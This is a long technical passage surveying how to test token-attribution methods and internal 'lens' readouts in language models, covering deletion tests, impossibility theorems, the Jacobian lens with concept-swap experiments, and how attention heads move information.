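A more basic objection is that real sentences don't contain zero vectors. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the change after a word is removed this way reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar input, not the role the word played. In the table, part of the drop of 1.4 could come from the missing plural and part from the zero vector itself.

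The choice of test can change whether a method appears better than random scores, as results from Huang and Chan show. They removed words from film reviews in steps of 5% and recorded how often Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict. Integrated gradients scored 0.169, slightly worse than random scores at 0.177. They then ran the test in the other direction on the same reviews, adding the highest-scoring words first, where a lower figure is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.128, clearly better than random scores at 0.172.

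Deletion tests also favour methods that score tokens by deleting them. Value Zeroing, which scores a token by blanking out its representation, had the best average deletion result on Llama. Huang and Chan point out that if the test measured changes in probability, Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper limit, since it measures nearly the same quantity. A high deletion result therefore shows that a method predicts the effects of deletion, which is useful only if the user wants to know those effects.

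Some methods damage the text less. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) drop whole phrases or sentences and limit how many they drop at once, which keeps the altered text close to the original. In their example, a model reads a short biography of Beyoncé and answers where she was born. Without the sentence that mentions Houston, it replies that the answer is not in the context. The shortened text is still ordinary English, so there is little doubt that the missing sentence caused the change. The cause is rarely as clear after dropping a single word from "The secretaries near the cars".

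### Soft deletion and the number of words kept

A softer test uses the scores as probabilities. Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which Zhao and Shan introduced in 2024, rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and keep or blank each token at random. Soft-NS keeps a token with a probability equal to its score, so it is a retention test. Soft-NC blanks it with that probability, so it is a deletion test. Both measure the distance D between the model's original next-token probabilities and the new ones, and compare it with the distance for a completely blank text:

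Soft-NS = (D(blank) − D(kept)) / D(blank), or zero if this is negative

Soft-NC = D(removed) / D(blank)

Huang and Chan found a flaw in this design. A method whose scores are high on average keeps more words in the retention test, and a text with more of its words produces an output closer to the original. Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average equals a fixed target π. Two invented methods illustrate it with a target of 0.5:

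| Token | Method A | A corrected (α = 0.48) | Method B | B corrected (α = 2.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| secretaries | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| near | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| cars | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Expected tokens kept | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Before the correction, method B keeps more than twice as many tokens as method A and would probably do better on the retention test. After the correction, the two are nearly the same, as they should be, since they rank the tokens identically. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

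The correction almost reverses the ranking. These are the retention results for film reviews on Llama 3.1 8B, with ranks among the eight methods that appear in both comparisons (DeepLIFT is a relative of integrated gradients that also uses a baseline):

| Method | Expected words kept | Original Soft-NS | Rank | Corrected | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 1 | 0.590 | 3 |
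| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 2 | 0.551 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 3 | 0.585 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 4= | 0.574 | 5 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 4= | 0.568 | 7 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 6 | 0.570 | 6 |
| Raw attention | 17 | 0.052 | 7 | 0.603 | 1 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 8 | 0.592 | 2 |

Random scores drop from second place to last, and the two methods that kept the fewest words rise to the top. The corrected figures are close together, so the original gaps between methods came largely from how many words each one kept.

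The corrected deletion measure is still affected by unnatural text. A Soft-NC value above 1 means blanking some of the words changed the output more than blanking all of them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, every method scored above 1.5 on Llama, and Grad-ELLM reached 2.40. Grad-ELLM ranks first on average, but without BoolQ it falls to fourth, behind Value Zeroing, raw attention and DeepLIFT. On SST2, a set of single-sentence film opinions, random scores ranked first of nine for one of the two models. Huang and Chan also report that the methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. They can't tell whether the tasks need that much context or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

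### Planted shortcuts and hidden messages

Tests with a known answer avoid the need to interpret the effects of damaging the input. One such test plants a shortcut in the training data. For example, a researcher might add a nonsense word to many film reviews, label all of those reviews positive, and include them in a classifier's training data. If inserting the word into a negative review then changes the prediction to positive, the classifier clearly relies on it, and a good attribution method should give it the highest score. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues used this design in *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2022) with BERT and an older type of network. Some of the most popular attribution methods did badly even on the simplest shortcuts, and no method was best in every case. A planted word is an unusually obvious cue, though, so a method that finds it may still miss subtler ones, such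 as whether a subject is singular or plural.

The needle-in-a-haystack test needs no retraining. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hide a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" inside a long irrelevant essay, and end the prompt by asking for the password. They keep only the cases that the model answers correctly. Because the password is invented, these answers can only have come from the hidden sentence. They measure the hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question.

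They tested seven methods, including two based on gradients and AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed as a cheaper substitute for removing tokens one at a time. On Llama 2 7B the hit ratios were, in per cent:

| Prompt length in tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
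| Length of gradient | 11.5 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Gradient × input | 12.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 6.6 |

Even the best of the seven gave almost four fifths of its score to irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens and over nine tenths at 4,000. At 4,000 tokens, gradient × input did slightly worse than giving every token the same score. In response, Zhang and colleagues propose a method that searches for the extra attention to each token that makes the answer most likely. It gave relevant text 42% of its score at 1,000 tokens and 19% at 4,000.

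The hit ratio falls partly because the relevant passage stays the same length while the essay grows, so it would fall even if every token had the same score. Dividing AT2's figures by the equal-score line gives 2.8, 4.9, 4.9 and 3.5, so an average relevant token stood out more at 4,000 tokens than at 1,000. For the length of the gradient, the same calculation gives 1.5, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.2. The irrelevant text gains because the hit ratio adds up the small scores of its thousands of tokens. This matters more to someone who wants to know what fraction of an answer came from a document than to someone who reads only the ten highest-scoring tokens.

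A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this distinction. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured the accuracy of Qwen 3 14B. With half of the tokens deleted, accuracy was 79.6% when they scored tokens by the length of the gradient and 45.5% when they deleted tokens at random. With 90% deleted, the figures were 41.0% and 3.6%. The model and task differ from those in the table, but a method can evidently rank tokens well enough to be useful while assigning most of its total score to the wrong ones.

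The misplaced scores cluster on common words such as "the" and "of", on punctuation and on sentence breaks. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes similar biases in other settings. For instance, integrated gradients tended to give full stops higher scores than commas. Newer models were not necessarily less prone to such biases, and in some cases a smaller bias towards certain positions came with a larger bias towards certain words. A high score on a comma is therefore weak evidence that the comma mattered.

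### The influence of in-context examples

The evidence for integrated gradients, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, is more favourable. *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (Datta, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt. It reports that the method reliably captured how much each example influenced the prediction. Later examples generally received higher scores, which agrees with results from methods that use no gradients.

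In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a known-answer test. In one of their tasks, most examples fit two rules, so "aa → aaaa" could mean "add two letters" or "double the number of letters". A single decisive example, such as "vvv → vvvvv", rules out doubling. A faithful method should give that example the highest score, or at least one of the two highest, because the model also needs an ambiguous example to compare it with. The tests covered six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families and included only questions that the model answered correctly.

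Integrated gradients was the least accurate of the three gradient methods on every task, and the plain length of the gradient was usually the best. Ye and colleagues suggest that the path from zero to a whole prompt passes through points that no longer represent the same task. However, the comparison was somewhat uneven, because they explained the probability of the right answer alone for integrated gradients, but the difference between the right answer and the answer under the rival rule for the other methods. As with "have" and "has", those targets can produce quite different scores. The two studies may also disagree because tracking influence across all the examples is a different task from picking out one of them.

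Removing examples one at a time did better than any gradient method, but it still missed many decisive examples. For Gemma 2 2B with ten examples, it gave the decisive one the top score 92% of the time in the add-or-double task, but only 50% to 56% of the time in four others. To find out why, Ye and colleagues left out the decisive example and checked which rule the model used without it. In a task about verb tense, the model answered 98% of questions correctly when its preferred rule was correct and 2% when it wasn't. Each rule was correct half of the time, so removing the decisive example changed the answer in about half of the cases. This explanation fits three of the four tasks well. In the fourth, the model's preference was much milder, yet removal still found the decisive example only 51% of the time.

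These misses may not all be errors. If the model would have given the same answer without the decisive example, a low score for that example could be correct. The mistake would then be assuming that the model needed the example just because the task depends on it.

### Randomised weights

An older check alters the model instead of the text. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting from the output end, and recomputed the explanations. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation of what it learned should change. For some popular methods, the explanations hardly changed, because those methods were mostly tracing edges in the image, which don't depend on what the network has learned.

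Binder, Weber and colleagues later showed two weaknesses of the check in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023). Uninformative, noise-like explanations pass easily because noise changes every time. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the strong signals from the lower layers in place, so even a good explanation should change only in part. The check remains useful as a control for other tools. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which classifiers accurately read linguistic information out of randomised embeddings, so high accuracy alone does not show that training put the information there.

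A practical check on token scores is to run the same method on an untrained copy of the model. If "secretaries" still scores highest, the ranking may reflect the word's position or the size of its embedding. If the ranking changes, the scores have passed only a weak test.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a limit on what certain scores can reveal, however carefully one computes them. Two functions of a single input are enough to see the idea:

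f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5, and 3 − 2x after that

The function g climbs from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both functions have risen from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients gives both a score of 1. For g, the average slope is half of 4 plus half of −2, which is 1. Now raise the input slightly:

| | Score at x = 1 | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.01 |
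|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| g | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

The output of f rises and the output of g falls. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether the output will rise or fall. A better formula would not help, because with one input, completeness alone forces the score to be 1.

The theorem extends this to many inputs, given conditions on the method and on the class of possible models. The method must satisfy attribution completeness and be linear, meaning that its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. The class of models must be moderately rich, which roughly means that it contains functions that can bend near the input as g does. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Under these conditions, a user inferring from the scores how the model behaves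 near the input can do no better than random guessing in the worst case.

The theorem does not show that trained language models usually behave like g, and it does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. At x = 1 the gradient is 1 for f and −2 for g, which correctly describes the effect of small changes in x. For g, it would be misleading about the overall change from x = 0 to x = 1, because g rose over that interval. The two methods measure different things, and users make mistakes when they interpret a result from one as if it came from the other.

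In response to their own result, Bilodeau and colleagues argue that a user with a specific question can often test it directly by running the model repeatedly. For example, to find out whether the verb depends on whether the nearest noun is singular or plural, a user can change "cars" to "car" in several hundred sentences and record the logit difference each time, without using attribution. Attribution scores are more useful when the prompt has 5,000 tokens and the user doesn't know which to change.

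Another limit applies when inputs carry overlapping information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair) at once. Training can produce equally accurate models that rely on different inputs, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one to the next. For example, in most English sentences the subject and the nearest noun would both predict the verb fairly well, and two equally accurate models could rely on them to different degrees. Averaging over many models gives a stable result but leaves the overlapping inputs tied. This limit is a problem for claims about models in general, but much less so for explanations of a single model.

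### Faithfulness as agreement with stated interventions

If the right score depends on the question, a definition of faithfulness should include the question. The one that Madsen and colleagues propose does. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* requires that, for every intervention in the family,

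| measured change in the output − change predicted from the scores | ≤ ξ

A check is *valid* only if training prepared the model for the altered inputs. Replacing one common noun with another meets this condition because it produces ordinary text, but using zero vectors usually doesn't.

Suppose integrated gradients compares the running sentence with the baseline "The secretary near the car", and gives 4.6 to "secretaries" and 0.5 to "cars". The next step is to make the changes and measure the fall in the logit difference (all numbers invented):

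| Change | Predicted fall | Measured fall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| secretaries → secretary | 4.6 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| cars → car | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

With a tolerance of 0.25, the scores are faithful for the subject but not for the attractor, whose score is more than twice its actual effect. Completeness guarantees a match between score and effect only in the last row, where the baseline replaces the whole sentence.

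The definition comes from Guide Labs, a company that uses it to promote its own model, Steerling-8B. That model was trained to fill in masked tokens, so masked inputs resemble its training data and deletion tests on it are valid under the definition. Its token scores are the measured effects of masking each token, so they automatically agree with the results of masking single tokens. The agreement condition therefore tests the scores only under other changes, such as masking two tokens at once. The definition works for any model, provided that the user specifies the interventions and the tolerance, which are needed to check any claim that a method is faithful.

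### A checking routine

For a new model or task, a reasonable check takes these steps:

1. Write the question as a change to the text, such as "would the verb change if the subject were singular?" Prefer changes that leave natural sentences.
2. Choose a target and baseline that match the question, and compute scores with at least two methods. Include random scores as a control.
3. On a few dozen inputs, make the changes and compare the measured effects with the predicted ones. Look at the direction as well as the size.
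4. Add some cases with a known answer that resemble the real task in length and style. For long documents, hide a fact in one and see where the scores go.
5. When using deletion or retention, report both, and remove the same number of words for every method.
6. Where a high-scoring word has a possible substitute in the text, change both together, since changing one may show no effect.
7. If the scores fail, report the measured effects instead. For a short text they may cost little more to compute.

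## Averaging gradients over many prompts to read internal vectors as words

The scores so far each explain one output on one text. To describe how the model behaves in general, a researcher can average them over many texts. Token scores must first be grouped by the token's role, such as "subject noun", because the second token of one sentence may play a different role from the second token of another. Scores for neurons and attention heads are easier to average, since the same neurons and heads process every text.

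The main risk is cancellation. Suppose half of the sentences in a dataset have plural subjects and half have singular ones, and three parts of a model contribute to "have" minus "has" as follows (invented numbers):

| Part | Plural subject | Singular subject | Average | Average size | Average towards the right verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the subject's number | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always favours "have" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
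| Adds noise | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The part that makes the verb agree has an average score of zero, lower than a part that ignores the subject. Averaging absolute values ranks it first, but ranks the noisy part second. The last column works best here because it uses the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, so helpful contributions have the same sign in every sentence. This requires knowing the right verb in advance. When nobody knows which contexts reverse a part's effect, plotting the separate scores or averaging them within groups of similar texts is safer.

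These averages still give only one number for each part of the model. Averaging the gradients before multiplying them by any activation gives a fixed map from the model's internal vectors to words.

### The logit lens

The simplest map of this kind, the logit lens, uses no gradients. Introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, it multiplies a residual-stream vector from a middle layer by the output matrix, which normally turns only the final vector into logits. *U-Space* (2026) points out that this treats the remaining layers as if they passed the vector on unchanged. That is a fair approximation near the output, because only a few layers remain to change the vector.

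The logit lens fails in earlier layers because later layers can read information in one direction and write the result in another. In an invented example, the stream has two entries and a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0). A later layer reads the first entry and adds twice its value to the second, so the final vector is (1, 2). If the output weights for the word "spider" are (0, 1), its logit is 2. The logit lens applies the same weights to the middle layer's (1, 0) and gets 0, even though that layer already represents "spider".

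Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, called the logit lens useful but often brittle. Their tuned lens uses a trained correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. This makes it good at predicting the next word, but a reader who wants to see the steps leading up to that word needs a different method.

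### Building the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) proposes a correction that uses gradients instead of training. The researchers first run the model on a prompt and choose a layer ℓ and a position t. They then compute how each entry of the final-layer vector, at t and at every later position t′, changes with each entry of the layer ℓ vector at t. This table of gradients is called a Jacobian. For a model the size of pythia-1b, it would have 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million entries.

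They average these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J(ℓ) = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

To read a vector h from layer ℓ, they apply the average and then the model's usual output step:

lens(h) = softmax( W_U × norm( J(ℓ) × h ) )

Here norm is the model's final rescaling and W_U is its output matrix. In the two-entry example, the Jacobian has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). It turns the vector (1, 0) into (1, 2), so "spider" gets its score of 2. Setting J(ℓ) to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

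Gurnee and colleagues describe the top-ranked words as those the vector is "disposed to make the model say". They mean only that adding slightly more of the vector to the stream would, on average over the corpus, raise the scores of these words at the current position or a later one. The words need not appear in the text. For example, after "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 produces "8", but the lens ranks "spider" highly in the model's middle layers.

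Each word's score is a form of gradient × input, in which the vector comes from the text under study and the gradient is averaged over other texts. In a single prompt, the gradient mixes a concept's general tendency to lead to its own name with whatever the model is doing with the concept there, such as counting legs. Averaging over many prompts tends to cancel out the particular uses and leave the general tendency. It would also cause the lens to miss a concept that makes its own name more likely in half of the contexts and less likely in the rest.

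Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken concept the model had to work out. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) recovered it most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. When a prompt required the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. The ranking reverses for predicting the next word, where the tuned lens is best and the J-lens worst.

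In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) attributes the difference to what each method measures. A trained readout learns what usually follows when a model is processing a topic such as basketball, so it picks up ideas that later layers have not yet computed. A gradient measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further processing. Nanda also points out that much of the measured lead over the logit lens comes from including later positions. For example, a fact about Michael Jordan may be in the residual stream at "Jordan" long before "basketball" is a likely next token.

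### Swapping one concept for another

A readout doesn't show whether the model uses the lens's directions, so Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping words. Each word has a lens vector, which is its row in W_U × J(ℓ). To exchange "spider" for "ant", they measured how much of each vector the stream contained, swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. If the vectors were at right angles and the stream contained 3.0 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" (invented numbers), it would contain 0.5 and 3.0 afterwards. When they made this swap at every token position in the prompt about webs, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

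They repeated the test on 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The swap made the matching answer the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", so swapping it could change the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers' own vectors and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda finds this persuasive, but in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he looked at. The ordering may therefore be less clear in other models.

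Another control built a vector for each hidden concept without using the lens, from average activations on prompts that imply it. Gurnee and colleagues split this vector into a part that 25 lens vectors could express, typically 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped each part on 90 questions:

| What they swapped | Answers that followed |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| Part expressible in lens vectors | 61% |
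| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The small part of each concept vector that the lens can express has most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the remainder works mainly by making later layers write the concept back into lens directions. These results are stronger evidence than the swaps alone, because the concept vectors came from an independent method.

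The swaps are less reliable when the model uses one vector for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such relations for countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the lens had shown the original concept only faintly, so the model may have stored that concept in a direction that no single word matches.

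### Suppressing the strongest lens directions

The second kind of test removes whatever the lens finds. At each position, across a band of layers, Gurnee and colleagues removed the stream's component along each of the ten most active lens vectors. They kept the component for any word that was among the ten most likely next tokens in the normal run, so that the test would not simply block the answer. The strongest version covered the widest band of layers.

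On the two-step questions, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Ordinary text suffered much less: at most positions the model's next-token prediction changed far less than on those questions. A set of 14 tasks showed the same split in Sonnet 4.5:

| Little or no loss under the heaviest suppression | Fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step questions |
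| Finding an answer in a passage | Open trivia questions |
| Judging sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Translating and summarising |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a cipher and writing sonnets |

School mathematics problems fell in between. The model lost less accuracy when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, which fits the idea that written steps can replace intermediate results held in the stream.

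In "The secretaries near the cars", the lens might not show "plural" at "secretaries" even if the model handles agreement correctly. The model could still judge sentences after the suppression, so basic grammar may not depend on the directions that the lens reads. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next clause had to be plural, and asked either for the next word or for the clause's grammatical number. When asked for the next word, the model continued correctly, but the name of the property appeared in the lens at few or no positions, compared with several when the question asked for it.

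However, an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence. Nanda expects the lens vectors to be noisy approximations, so removing them takes out only part of a concept. The unaffected tasks may have relied on the part that remained.

### Noisy early layers

In roughly the first third of the model, J-lens readouts are mostly uninterpretable. Either these layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens fails to read it. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical reason to suspect the lens. Their August 2026 analysis asks when an average gradient is a good summary of a curved function. For a single input x that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), a result known as Stein's lemma gives the answer:

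average of f′(x) = covariance of f(x) and x / variance of x

The right-hand side is the slope of the straight line that best fits f across the data. The average gradient is then the best linear readout, even though each gradient describes only a tiny neighbourhood. The same holds for vectors. Without the normal distribution, the two can come apart, as the function f(x) = x³ shows:

| Values of x | Average gradient | Slope of the best line |
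|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 or 1, equally often | 3 | 1 |

In the second row, x and f both rise from −1 to 1, so the correct slope is 1 and the average gradient is three times too large. An activation that is usually either off or strongly on would be closer to this case than to a bell curve. Curvature is a separate source of error. Even in the first row, the line 3x fits x³ poorly at most points. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink in layers closer to the output, which would explain why the early layers are noisy.

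The theorem does not explain what makes a readout useful. The tuned lens is also a fitted linear map but was worse at exposing intermediate steps, so being close to the best-fitting linear map cannot fully explain the J-lens's success. The analysis also treats the model's later vectors as a function of one intermediate vector, although they depend on other positions too.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its near neighbours, and others involve a few positions with unusually wide influence. The researchers rebuilt the lens from only the strongest pairs and counted the layer-and-position cells where a known concept reached the top ten. The average count over six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1 with the strongest 20% of pairs, but fell to 16.5 with the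 strongest 1%. Filtering did not improve results on two-step questions.

The R-lens, introduced by Blank and colleagues (2026) in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, keeps the same averaging but changes the backward pass. It applies rules from relevance propagation to normalisation and gated neurons, which limits the errors that build up over many layers. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens shows it only in layer 14. Removing the R-lens direction for the hidden concept also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction in nearly all the models tested. At least some early layers therefore hold readable content that the J-lens does not show. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, and because its rules alter the gradients, its scores no longer strictly estimate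 the effect of a small change.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combine several of these ideas in the J++ lens. They group the activations at each layer into clusters, compute an average Jacobian for each cluster, and add the averages together using learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens rules and filters out words that keep appearing for no reason. It still uses one matrix per layer. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens.

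### Concepts longer than one token

All these lenses rank single tokens, but many concepts have no single-token name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "photo", which could stand for photoperiodism or many other words. Adding the vectors of a phrase's tokens does not help much, since "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for words chosen in advance. They have Claude write passages that lead up to a word without using it, average the model's activations at the end of those passages, and contrast the result with the averages for other words. Swapping the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven vectors changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Each word requires a few hundred forward passes, and the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the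 tuned lens does.

Concept Lens generates candidate phrases instead of taking them from a fixed list. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) use highly ranked tokens as possible first words and let the model complete them with the prompt in view. They then put each candidate into a fixed, unrelated text, extract a vector for it and compare that vector with the original activation. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B has to infer "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon". Concept Lens ranks "black hole" first, while the J-lens ranks "black" eighth.

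Across 2,400 prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, Concept Lens put the right concept in its top ten for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the candidates by hand, the figure rose to between 80% and 99%, depending on the model and the lens. The main difficulty is therefore generating the right candidate, and a concept missing from the readout may never have been one of the candidates.

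### The averaging corpus and the choice of model

The lens depends somewhat on the texts used for the average, but ten prompts were enough for it to beat the logit and tuned lenses on Sonnet 4.5, and restricting the corpus to particular kinds of text did not meaningfully improve it. Using few prompts saves compute, because each one needs one backward pass per entry of the final vector. Nanda used 25 prompts for Qwen 3.6 27B. With sequences of only 128 tokens, however, the average contains no examples of a concept that affects the text thousands of tokens later.

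The choice of model may matter more. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that in GPT-2 small the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested, even after the J-lens was refitted on 150 sequences. Part of this result was to be expected, because Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens poor at predicting the next word. But the J-lens also did worse on a task where it should have done better. The favourable evidence comes from much larger models, so anyone using the lens on a small one should first test it on prompts with known intermediate steps.

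Even a clear readout doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Nanda distinguishes finding the variables a model stores from finding the algorithm that computes them, and says the J-lens mainly does the first. If "Japan" appears at the last word of the sushi prompt, the lens doesn't show which attention head, if any, brought it there from "sushi".

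## Reading attention heads

A reader looking for the head that brought "Japan" to the last word of the sushi prompt might start with attention patterns, which are easy to display and already look like token scores. However, a pattern shows only where a head drew information from, not what the information was or whether it affected the output.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split a head's computation into two parts. Query-key matching sets the weights:

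score(i, j) = (W_Q x(i)) · (W_K x(j)) / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ exp(score(i, k)), summed over all positions k up to i

The value-output path determines what the head adds to the residual stream:

output(i) = Σ weight(i, j) × W_O W_V x(j), summed over all positions j up to i

x(i) is the vector at the position that receives information, and x(j) is the vector at a position that may supply it. The four matrices stay fixed after training. The query W_Q x(i) and the key W_K x(j) each have d entries, often 64 or 128. The product W_O W_V x(j), which we call the moved vector, is what the head would add if it put all its weight on position j.

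A head that carries the subject's number to the last position of the running sentence might behave like this at "cars" (invented numbers, which reproduce the attention pattern from the first section):

| Token | Score | Weight | Effect of moved vector on "have" minus "has" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| secretaries | 3.8 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| near | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
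| the | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| cars | 1.5 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | | 1.76 |

With "The secretary near the cars", the attention weights could stay the same, but the moved vector at the subject would now have an effect of −2.0, and the total would fall from 1.76 to −1.44. The attention pattern would look identical for both sentences, although the head favours "have" in the plural sentence and "has" in the singular one. The attractor "cars" adds a small 0.16 towards "have", which is the wrong verb in the singular sentence.

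The scores also need explaining. "Secretaries" and "cars" are both plural nouns, so their keys must differ in some other way. For example, an earlier head might have added information to the stream at "cars" indicating that the noun follows a preposition. Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition when one head's output changes the keys of a later head. They also report that in models slightly larger than those they analysed, heads often copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is roughly what the table describes.

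The split also explains some odd errors. In a one-layer model without feed-forward layers, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also do so for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The current word, "in" or "at", affects the attention weight on "keep", but the vector that the head moves depends only on "keep".

A large weight need not mean a large contribution. Suppose a head reads from two tokens whose moved vectors, at full weight, would add 0.1 and 5 to a logit (invented numbers):

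| | Weight | Effect at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Token B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

Token B receives a tenth of the attention and supplies 85% of the head's effect on the logit.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, the best-known argument about attention weights, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights identify the words responsible for a prediction. The paper predates most of today's language models. Its experiments mainly used recurrent networks with a single attention layer before the output. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a text word by word.

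Their correlation test ranked words by attention and compared that ranking with the ones produced by gradients and by leaving out one word at a time. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than with attention on almost every dataset.

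τ on film reviews rose to about 0.65 for a simple network that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that τ is lower for recurrent networks because their vector at each word already contains information about other words. The vectors in a transformer also contain such information.

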